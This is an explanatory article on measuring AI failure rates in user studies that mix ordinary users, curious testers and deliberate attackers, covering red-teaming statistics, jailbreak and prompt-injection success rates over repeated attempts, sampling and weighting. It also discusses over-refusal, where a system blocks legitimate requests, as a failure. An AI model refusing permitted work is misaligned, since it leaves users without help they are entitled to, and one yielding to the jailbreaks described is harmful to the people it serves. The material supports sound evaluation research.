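# Designing alignment user studies when some participants are trying to break the system

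## Why the same AI system looks safer or less safe depending on who tests it

In an alignment user study, people use an AI system while researchers record how often it misbehaves, meaning that it acts against its developers' rules or its users' interests. The main result is usually a failure rate, which is the share of replies, conversations or users for which something goes wrong. This rate depends on the participants as well as the system, and it can differ severalfold between groups testing the same system.

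Suppose a company builds a meal-planning chatbot that must never suggest an ingredient its user is allergic to. The company tests it on three groups of a hundred people, and each person has one conversation. People in the first group want dinner, and 2 of their conversations end with a dangerous recipe. People in the second group want to see how silly the chatbot can get, so they invent absurd diets and contradict themselves, and 10 of their conversations end with a dangerous recipe. The company pays the third group to make the chatbot fail, and they succeed in 40 conversations. In this invented example, the company could accurately report a failure rate of 2%, 10% or 40% for the same chatbot, depending on which group it cites.

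Benign users use the system for its intended purpose and do not want it to fail. Curious users test its limits out of interest or for fun and do not plan to use the output. Adversarial users deliberately try to make the system break its rules, whether from malice, for pay or as testers. The user mix of a study or deployment is the share of its users in each of these three groups.

Adversarial users do not always produce the worst score. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot evaluation that scored applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more risk. A real meal planner scored 3.39 with testers told to break it and 2.80 with people planning ordinary meals. But an application for discussing television series without spoilers scored worse with ordinary users, at 4.29, than with adversarial ones, at 3.55. Most of the gap on the television application came from the participants'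 own opinions, which the two groups gave on different questionnaires. The annotators who labelled the conversations scored the two groups almost the same.

### What the common measures count

In red teaming, people or programs are assigned to make the system fail, while in field testing people use it for ordinary tasks. A jailbreak is an input meant to bypass a model's safety training or filters.

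Red teaming usually yields an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave that succeed. Researchers differ in what they count as one attempt. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), they commonly put each forbidden request to the model up to *K* times and count the request as a success if any try succeeds. If every try works independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, a person who asks once has a 1% chance of success, and a person who asks 90 times has about a 60% chance. Some of the difference in success rates between casual and determined users may therefore come from how many times they try.

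How safe a system looks also depends on how testers decide whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that relied on translation into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when another language model checked for a specific and convincing answer. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

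Prevalence, unlike attack success rate, is the failure rate over all real use of a deployed system. A chatbot can have a high attack success rate and a low prevalence if few of its users attack it, and measuring how many do requires records of real use. Over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request, is also a failure. NIST counts it as a violation when an application withholds permitted content or releases prohibited content. A tester looking for prohibited output has little reason to record an over-refusal, but it is the main failure for a user who only wanted a recipe.

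Even when every tester is trying to break the system, the failure rate they find depends on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to long lists of harms with criteria for each. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, using another language model as the attacker and varying only the instructions. Very broad and very exact descriptions of the target harm both produced more failures than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Because the attackers were simulated, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a human study. Still, a report that gives an attack success rate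 without the testers' instructions leaves out part of the method.

### What a person wants, types and could do with the answer

A novelist, a joker and a criminal each ask a chatbot, "How do thieves get into a locked car?" The novelist has a character who steals one, the joker wants a screenshot to show friends that the chatbot will tell you anything, and the criminal has picked out a car. If the chatbot's rules forbid the answer, the novelist is a benign user who has strayed near a limit, the joker is a curious user and the criminal is an adversarial one, even though all three sent the same text. The possible harm depends on more than the type of user and the text. Only the criminal is likely to steal anything, and the reply may add nothing to what the criminal already knew.

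Safety research often works from the text of prompts alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sorted about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning requests that seem legitimate but could do harm if answered in enough detail. They judged each prompt only by its text, and they concede that such judgements are subjective and that their classifier is biased towards suspicion. They also show that phrasing can change a model's response. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, OpenAI's o3 model answered the drier one in full and refused the blunter one. Their remedy was to train later models on whether the *output* is safe, so that training focuses on the harm that could follow rather than on what the user wants.

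*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the declared purpose of each task. Each of its 115 sets of prompts gives one task in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious wording, and a set counts as safe only if the model replies safely to all three. Models with similar average safety scored differently on this stricter measure. This is a useful test of how a model responds to stated intent, but a criminal has every reason to lie about theirs.

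Researchers running a user study cannot be sure from a transcript alone which kind of user produced it. They have to assign participants' intentions beforehand or ask about them, and should expect errors if they infer them from the text.

### Why people attack language models

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of attackers' motives. It is based on interviews with 28 people who deliberately made language models, the text-generating programs inside chatbots, misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, mainly on Slack, Discord and Twitter, and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, a penetration tester, a game designer and someone who did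 inventory at a cannabis farm, and many of them demonstrated an attack on screen. The researchers tagged the 1,603 minutes of recordings passage by passage, built their categories from the tags, and judged 28 interviews enough because the later ones added little.

Most interviewees attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described idly wondering what a model would do, then noticing that an hour or two had passed. Asked why they did it, another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried, and wanted to expose weaknesses before companies built products on the models or to counter the belief that developers had their systems under control. Some did the work for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned the credit people get on social media for a good example. Their goals also varied. They played games where the aim was to get forbidden advice from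 a model, made things to post, and looked for security holes, bias, toxic language and falsehoods.

None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm. Their attacks still matter for measuring failures, because the model receives the same input whatever the motive. Playful attackers also publish their tools. Even interviewees on professional red teams got theirs from Twitter, where criminals can read the same posts. Playful attackers probably find different failures too, because someone who wants a laugh looks for the strangest reply. A study full of such people may find a lot of offensive text but few ordinary errors, such as ones that would spoil a dinner.

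The interviewees distinguished between output that a person had sought and output that arrived unasked, and between harm to the person typing and harm to others. Both distinctions affect how serious a failure under attack is. Someone who goads a chatbot for twenty turns until it becomes abusive is hardly a victim, but a chatbot that reveals private information after twenty turns is still dangerous, because nobody can predict when it will do so again. Treating every failure under attack as less serious would ignore the difference between these cases.

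These 28 interviewees cannot show how common each motive is, because the sampling method sought out people who were visible and willing to talk. Inie and colleagues also mostly avoid reporting counts, since they wanted to find the range of motives rather than make statistical predictions, and an unusual answer is as interesting as a typical one for that purpose. Most of the interviewees were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to talk. The reported absence of malice rests on what interviewees said about themselves. It is also partly true by definition, because the study treats red teaming as an openly shared, non-malicious activity, so a fraudster who keeps a working jailbreak private fits neither the sample nor the definition. One of the three people who coded the transcripts had also been an interviewee. The interviews also describe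 an early period, and many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models by the time *PLOS ONE* published the peer-reviewed version (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025). The motives may have lasted better, but the interviews cannot show whether they did.

Grosse and Ebert (2025) later supplied some of the missing counts in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In mid-2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 231 said they had tried to get something the chatbot had at first refused: 129 were exploring its limits, 121 were amusing themselves and 120 wanted particular information, with some giving more than one reason. This is much better evidence about ordinary users than the interviews are. It is still weak evidence about malice, because the questionnaire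 offered only those three reasons and a space for others, and both a novelist and a criminal could choose "wanted information". Two people wrote in other reasons. One had needed a gory scene for a book, and the other was sure the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Both seem to be benign users who had run into over-refusal, though their conversation logs might well look like attempted jailbreaks.

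Smaller studies offer similar evidence. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collected 609 prompts from conversations in which Korean users tested and toyed with a social chatbot and then posted the results. In *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 92 people of varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks. Those without technical training could do it, although people who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. Curious users therefore do not need much expertise to get past safeguards. Curiosity also influences professionals, and researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) commonly said they took up the subject after watching users get around safeguards and share the conversations online. None of these studies can identify a person who intends harm and does not disclose it.

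### Attacking the model and corrupting the data

Grosse and Ebert removed 137 respondents who had failed a quality check, contradicted their earlier statement that they used chatbots, or finished in less than half the median time. They kept the 231 who had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal, because the survey was partly meant to find such people.

In any user study, attacking the model is different from corrupting the data. Participants attack the model by trying to make it misbehave, which may be what the researchers want to observe. Giving false answers or careless ratings corrupts the data, and no researcher wants that because it makes the record of what the system did unreliable. Either can happen without the other. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. A tester who attacked skillfully but overstated how many had worked would leave useful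 transcripts and an inaccurate questionnaire. A crowdworker, who is paid per task through an online platform, might use a meal planner in good faith and then rate every recipe as accurate without reading it.

Attacks can also be counted as ordinary use. Suppose that 5 of the 100 people in the imaginary dinner group were secretly trying to break the chatbot. At the rates given earlier, the group would produce about 4 failures instead of 2. The company would then overstate the danger to ordinary diners by a factor of two, even though every transcript was accurate. Deleting the five transcripts would throw away evidence about attacks, so it is better to record what each participant was trying to do, through the instructions or a question afterwards, and to report the groups separately.

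The designer of such a study then has to decide whom to recruit and how much each group should count in any combined figure. The sample should include both people who want dinner, to show what customers usually experience, and attackers, to show what an attacker can do. Each group's results are multiplied by a weight, chosen so that the total represents a particular population or concern. If the company weights the three groups by their shares among its customers, nearly all of whom want dinner, its chatbot fails about 2% of the time. If it gives the most weight to what a determined attacker could achieve, the figure moves towards 40%.

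## How to sample and weight users with different intentions

The overall failure rate of an AI system is a weighted average of the failure rates among its different users. Let *w* be a group's share of all conversations, and *f* the fraction of that group's conversations in which the system misbehaves. Multiplying the two for each group and adding the results gives the overall rate *R*:

*R* = *w*(benign) × *f*(benign) + *w*(curious) × *f*(curious) + *w*(adversarial) × *f*(adversarial)

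This is simple arithmetic and holds for any system, provided every conversation belongs to exactly one group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that benign users hold 95% of the conversations with a chatbot, curious users 4% and adversarial users 1%. Model A fails in 0.1% of benign conversations, 1% of curious ones and 20% of adversarial ones. The overall failure rate is then *R* = 0.095% + 0.04% + 0.2%, or about 0.34%. Adversarial users account for about 60% of the failures, despite holding only 1% of the conversations. If their share rises to 5% and the benign share falls to 91%, *R* more than triples to about 1.1%, even though the model hasn't changed.

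Suppose the company also has Model B, which resists attacks better but makes more mistakes with ordinary users. It fails in 0.3% of benign conversations, 1% of curious ones and 5% of adversarial ones. When adversarial users hold 1% of conversations, Model B's overall failure rate is about 0.38%, slightly worse than Model A's. When they hold 5%, it is about 0.56%, half of Model A's. Model B has the lower overall rate once the adversarial share passes about 1.3%. Switching from A to B raises the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points in benign conversations and lowers it by 15 points in adversarial ones, so the models tie at 75 benign conversations per adversarial one.

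The same reversal appears in published work on image recognition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a graph comparing three image classifiers as attackers become more common. One of them, from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), was trained to respond alike to an image and to a copy altered to fool it. This pairing lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so it was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another classifier, trained on ordinary and altered images without the pairing, beat the paired classifier on ordinary images and the undefended one on altered images, but it was never the best overall at any share of attackers.

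The 7.1% threshold relies on Kannan and colleagues' report that their classifier was right 27.9% of the time under attack, a figure that later tests called into question. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps instead of the original 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They tested the publicly released version, and the developers replied that the original results came from other, unreleased models. If the lower figure is right, no share of attackers justifies the defence, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images without raising it under attack.

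Such a threshold is therefore only as reliable as the adversarial failure rate behind it, and that rate depends on how hard the attackers try. Security researchers deal with this by stating a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. The claim "Model A fails in 20% of adversarial conversations" is incomplete in the same way. A usable version might add that testers each had an hour to get a recipe containing a named allergen, without access to the model's internals.

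### Sampling each group separately

Suppose the company can test Model A in 10,000 conversations. If it draws them at random from all use, only about 100 will be adversarial. The standard error, the typical gap between an estimate and the true value, will be about 0.058 percentage points for *R* but 4 points for the adversarial failure rate, because that estimate rests on about 20 failures.

In stratified sampling, researchers draw from each group separately. They define groups that don't overlap, find each group's share of real use, choose how many conversations to test from each, and pick those conversations at random within the group. To estimate the overall failure rate, they multiply each group's failure rate by its share of real use, not its share of the sample, and add up the results.

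The usual rule for dividing up the trials, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives each group trials in proportion to its share times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so for Model A it is about 0.032 in the benign group, 0.099 in the curious group and 0.4 in the adversarial group. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.030, 0.004 and 0.004. The benign group therefore gets about 79% of the trials, and each of the others about 10.5%.

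| Group | Share of real use | Trials | Expected failures | Weight per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95% | 7,900 | 7.9 | 1.20 |
| Curious | 4% | 1,050 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| Adversarial | 1% | 1,050 | 210 | 0.095 |

This sample contains about 228 failures in 10,000 conversations, a raw rate of 2.3%, nearly seven times the true rate. To correct this, each trial is weighted by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the sample, so a benign trial counts for 0.95 ÷ 0.79, or 1.20. The weighted failures add up to 33.5, which gives the correct rate of 0.34%. The standard error falls to about 0.038 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need around 23,000 conversations to match it. For the adversarial rate alone, the standard error falls from 4 percentage points to about 1.2.

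Most of the gain in precision comes from how the trials are divided among the groups. If the company stratified but kept each group at its natural share, the standard error of *R* would be 0.054 points, hardly better than with random sampling. Splitting the trials into equal thirds would reduce it only to 0.053, but might still be sensible if the company cared more about each group's rate than about the total.

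Neyman's rule requires the failure rates that the study is meant to measure. Researchers usually guess these rates from a small pilot, but the guess can be badly wrong when failures are rare. A pilot of 200 benign conversations with Model A has about an 82% chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign no further trials to the group that makes up 95% of use. A designer should set a minimum number of trials for every group before applying the rule.

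The calculation also treats every trial as independent. If 21 testers hold 50 adversarial conversations each, the 1,050 transcripts reflect the ideas of only 21 people. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person's conversations. With *m* = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,050 conversations carry about as much information as 178 from different people. The money is usually better spent on recruiting more testers for less time each.

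Researchers also oversample and reweight to estimate very rare model failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples replies from deliberately unsafe versions of language models, made by altering the models' internal activity. It then multiplies each result by the original model's probability of giving that reply divided by the unsafe version's. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

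Both methods deal with a model's replies, whereas a user study samples people, but the same dangers apply. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the risk of "under-coverage", in which the altered sampling rarely reaches some of the real failures. The few that it does reach then get very large weights, which make the estimate unstable. In a study of 10,000 conversations, a group that accounts for 1% of real use but only one sampled conversation would have a weight of 100. If that conversation were a failure, it would add one percentage point to *R*, three times Model A's failure rate.

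*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by mixing some ordinary sampling with targeted sampling. A user study can do the same by recruiting some participants at random from all users. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a method that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trials, which steadies the result when the weights are very unequal. When researchers use a risk score to choose what to test, stratifying also helps because it protects the estimate against a badly calibrated score, which is why *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two.

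Weighting can't correct for the absence of a group whose members never took part. Criminals don't volunteer for user studies, so researchers hire testers to stand in for them, and reweighting treats those testers as a random sample of real attackers. The testers may be more skilled than the average attacker, or less persistent because they stop when the session ends. The standard error doesn't account for that difference.

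### When nobody knows the user mix

A study can measure failure rates, but the shares of benign, curious and adversarial users must come from another source, and there may be no usage records before a product's release. Errors in the assumed shares can matter more than sampling error. If the adversarial share is really 2% and the company assumed 1%, Model A's overall failure rate is 0.53% instead of 0.34%. That difference is about five times the standard error of the stratified estimate, and testing more conversations won't reduce it.

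Even with records, the company has to decide which conversations were adversarial, and small labelling errors greatly distort the estimated size of a small group. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of adversarial conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the true adversarial share is 1%, it flags about 1.9% of conversations, and more than half of those are not adversarial. The company would conclude that the adversarial share was above the 1.3% threshold and choose Model B, when Model A was better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in counting users in mental distress, and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

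If people have checked a sample of the labels, the company can correct the flagged share by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the actual rate is 1.5% and the company believes it is 1%, the corrected share is about 1.6%, which is again on the wrong side of the threshold.

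A study can avoid estimating the shares separately by testing new models on a uniform sample of real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A study without access to real conversations can instead report its result for a range of shares. The table does this for the two invented models, keeping curious users at 4%.

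| Adversarial share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.34% |
| 1% | 0.34% | 0.38% |
| 2% | 0.53% | 0.42% |
| 5% | 1.13% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 2.13% | 0.80% |

A reader no longer needs the exact adversarial share, only whether it is likely to be above or below 1.3%. A company confident that its share is between 0.2% and 0.8% can choose Model A, but one whose estimate ranges from 0.5% to 3% cannot tell from the study which model to choose.

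Most of the uncertainty in the threshold comes from the benign group. If the company tests each model in 7,900 benign conversations, it can expect about 8 failures from Model A and 24 from Model B. With so few failures, a 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about 0.06 to 0.34 percentage points, which puts the threshold anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 2.1%. To choose between these two models, the company would learn more from extra ordinary conversations than from extra red teaming, even if it is worried about attackers.

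### Messages, conversations and users

The rates so far are per conversation. Rates per message or per user can be very different for the same events. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A user is counted after one such message, even if they also sent dozens of messages about other things.

When some users are attackers, the choice between measuring their share of users and their share of conversations can change which model looks better. Suppose adversarial users are 1% of users and each holds ten times as many conversations as any other user. They then account for about 9% of conversations. Model A fails in 2.0% of all conversations and Model B in 0.8%, so Model B is clearly better. A company that took the 1% from a survey of users and used it as the share of conversations would have chosen Model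 A.

Attackers also retry, so a system's failure rate per attacker can be much higher than its failure rate per attempt. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and the average success rate doesn't show how much their chances of success vary. If one of 100 attackers has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do, the average success rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts each, still only one attacker has succeeded. Any variation of this kind between attackers, requests or targets makes the share who eventually succeed smaller than the formula predicts from the average. Learning can have the opposite effect, since a person who reads each refusal and adjusts may do better on the twentieth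 attempt than on the first.

Published success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, are mostly lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would be about 38% and 99%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, compared with about 38% if attempts were independent. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have overstated the risk from persistent attackers.

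Attack success also depends on the setting, so an average across settings can be misleading. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Retrying can also reverse how two models rank on safety. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. One Llama model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but it did so at least once for 74% of them in 10,000 samples. At first it gave harmful replies to fewer requests than a Qwen model of similar size, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more.

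A better formula, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), gives every query its own probability. The chance of at least one failure among *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that query *i* draws out the bad behaviour. Much of the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper's method uses the ten highest in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

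Forecasting from test queries assumes that later queries will come from the same source, but real adversaries may adapt. For a mixed population, this means forecasting each group from its own queries, then combining the forecasts. Even a large sample of requests for dinner recipes provides almost no information about the most dangerous request an attacker will think of.

A study can either fix the number of attempts each tester gets or record it and report success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The right number depends on the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited image, which would make a limit on attempts realistic. Someone attacking a model they have downloaded and run themselves can make as many attempts as their resources allow.

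### Four ways to weight the groups

Weights need not match real use. To train their classifiers, Kannan and colleagues added the average error on ordinary images to the average error on attacked ones, as if attackers supplied half of all images. This worked better than training on attacked images alone, but it was not an estimate of how common attackers are. At the original user mix, the ranking of the two invented models depends on what the weights are meant to represent.

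| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency of use | 0.34% | 0.38% | A |
| By expected harm, if an adversarial failure is ten times as bad (harm per 1,000 conversations) | 21 | 8 | B |
| By the worst group | 20% | 5% | B |
| Separate figures (benign, curious, adversarial) | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 0.3%, 1%, 5% | No ranking |

Weighting by frequency of use gives the prevalence of failures, which the company can usefully check against records after release. But it counts a spoiled dinner and a stolen identity as one failure each, and the failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. If Model A's 10,000 conversations include 33.5 failures and the company attracts another 9,500 benign conversations, the failures rise to 43 and the failure rate falls from 0.34% to 0.22%, even though attacks succeed as often as before.

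Weighting by expected harm multiplies each group's frequency of failure by its severity. This comes closest to what most people want to know, and companies already make such judgements elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues note that designers of spam filters treat losing an important email as worse than letting spam through. The severity numbers are hard to agree on, however. With 1% adversarial use, Model B becomes better once an adversarial failure counts as more than about 1.27 times as bad as a benign one. For a meal planner, an adversarial failure may count for much less, since an attacker who tricks the system into suggesting peanuts is unlikely to eat them. For a system that could help someone build a weapon, the harm falls on other people, and the multiplier might be in the thousands. There are no data to set that multiplier, yet it would mostly determine the total.

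This calculation should also include over-refusal, because leaving it out amounts to giving it a severity of zero. Anthropic describes a filter with an adjustable "safety margin", which blocks requests unless they look clearly safe. A wider margin gives more assurance that harmful requests won't get through, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more over-refusal among benign users in exchange for protection against adversarial ones.

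Judging a system by its worst group does not require knowing what share of users each group makes up, which helps when those shares are unknown. It suits cases where a single successful attack would be a disaster, and it keeps good results for the majority from hiding bad results for a small group. As a general rule, it is too harsh. A chatbot that refuses everything would also score perfectly unless over-refusal counted as a failure. In a passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues that gives his own view, Ian Goodfellow says it is unrealistically pessimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is always present, and unrealistically optimistic to assume that one never is.

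The worst-group figure also depends on how finely researchers divide the users. If the true failure rate is 2% for everyone and a study splits its participants into 20 groups of 50, there is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 6% or more through luck alone. If the adversarial group has the lowest rate, the attackers were probably weak, because an attacker can always do what an ordinary user does. Gilmer and colleagues call a similar pattern, in which a defence seems to hold up better against a strictly stronger attacker, "hardness inversion", and treat it as evidence of an incomplete test.

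Finally, researchers can report each group separately, as some threat models do for attackers and ordinary users. Separate figures hide no value judgement, and they stay valid when the user mix changes. However, they don't settle which model to release unless one is better in every group, in which case no weights are needed. A company's marketing department can also quote only the flattering figure. Separate figures are still the best ones to publish first, because a reader can calculate any of the other three measures from them by supplying shares and severities, but can't recover the separate rates from a total.

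### Attackers who respond to the defence

All of these calculations treat the shares and failure rates as fixed, which is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers adapt to what works. Suppose the company releases Model B, and somebody finds a reliable jailbreak and posts it online. The failure rate in adversarial conversations might rise from 5% to 40%, and the share of conversations that are adversarial from 1% to 3% as others try the jailbreak. The overall failure rate would then rise from 0.38% to about 1.5%, which is higher than the test estimate for either model at the original mix.

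An effective defence can also produce misleading figures. Suppose half of the adversarial conversations with Model B come from casual attackers, who succeed 2% of the time, and half from persistent ones, who succeed 8% of the time. The company begins suspending accounts, and the casual attackers give up. The attack success rate rises from 5% to 8%, even though no attacker has become more skilled and there are fewer successful attacks.

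Gilmer and colleagues distinguish cases by who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method before the defender builds the model, the method produces a stable kind of input that the defender can collect and train against. If the attacker can study the finished model, the attacks change with the defence, so there is no stable kind of input to collect. Spammers and the developers of email filters, for example, have been adjusting to each other for decades. A red-teaming exercise done before a fix tests the old defence, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well the fix will withstand people who have seen it.

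A study can observe some of the ways adversarial users adapt by inviting the same testers back after each fix and letting them share what they have learned. It should report the date and model version with every adversarial failure rate, and repeat the adversarial part more often than the benign part.

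## Experiments that tell testers whether to use the system or attack it

The weighting formulas require a failure rate for each group of users. The most direct way to measure these rates is an experiment in which researchers tell some people to use a system for its intended purpose and others to break it.

The pilot evaluation of NIST's ARIA programme, which produced the television and meal-planner scores in the opening section, did this with real applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios. A television guide had to discuss a series without spoilers, a meal planner had to respect its user's diet, and a travel planner had to give factual advice.

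These harmless tasks stood in for risks that NIST could not test directly. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) explains that hiding the end of a television series represents withholding dangerous information, such as how to obtain biological materials. This assumes that people try to get forbidden information in much the same way whatever the subject.

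### Three ways to test the same application

NIST tested each application with fixed prompts, red teamers and field testers. The fixed prompts came in short scripts, which one engineer usually ran. The meal planner's eight prompts asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy, for under $50 and so on.

NIST told the red teamers to "adversarially interact with the application and 'break' its guardrails". A guardrail here is a rule about what the application must share and what it must withhold, so a red teamer could succeed by getting a spoiler out of the television guide or by making it withhold harmless facts. One suggested goal for the travel planner was to get a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST's instructions to field testers of the meal planner began, "Suppose you want to plan a meal or recipe", and NIST asked them to use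 their own dietary restrictions or preferences. They could keep exchanging messages until they felt they had the information they needed.

The red teamers came from an online contest open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). The contest ran in September and October 2024 as a capture-the-flag exercise, a computer security format in which players score points by completing assigned attacks.

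Expert annotators labelled the conversations from all three kinds of testing, and both groups of human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the labels and answers to risk scores out of 10 and published the scores for three example applications. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores are based on 196 annotated sessions and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

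| Kind of testing | A (travel planner) | B (television guide) | C (meal planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The scores can be compared only within a column, because each column covers a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues also warn against using them to rank models, since the method does not yet measure uncertainty.

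Greenberg and colleagues confirm that each application's overall score is the highest of the three scores above it, so each application is judged by its worst group. The highest score came from attackers for the travel planner, ordinary users for the television guide and a script for the meal planner.

The meal planner shows the weakness of this rule. Its 6.30 came from small samples, as Greenberg and colleagues point out, so it may be partly luck. On basic functionality, the annotators gave it 9.00 with the scripted prompts but only 1.88 with field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that it may handle single scripted prompts badly, that the script may not resemble how people plan meals, or that ordinary users may have missed faults the annotators saw. If a company expected 99% of its users to be ordinary diners and 1% attackers, weighting by use would give the meal planner a score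 of 2.81.

### Why ordinary use scored worse than attack

The television guide scored worse in field testing than in red teaming mainly because of the testers' own answers. Each overall score is the average of an annotator score and a score from the testers' answers. The annotator score was 3.58 for field testing and 3.75 for red teaming, while the testers' score was 5.00 for field testing and 3.34 for red teaming.

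From the red teamers, NIST used the number of successful attacks they reported and their rating of how relevant the replies were. From the field testers, it used ratings of helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and satisfaction, and whether the application had revealed spoilers. The field testers rated the television guide as mediocre on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, with 5.00 on each. They gave it 1.67 on accuracy and 0.00, the best possible score, on spoilers.

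The reversal also depends on how NIST combined the answers. It took the mean of the red teamers' scores but the median (the middle value) of the field testers' scores. The median of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00 is 5.00, but the mean is 3.33, almost the same as the red teamers' 3.34. If NIST had used the mean for both groups, the reversal would have disappeared, because the television guide would have scored about 3.46 in field testing, slightly better than its 3.55 in red teaming.

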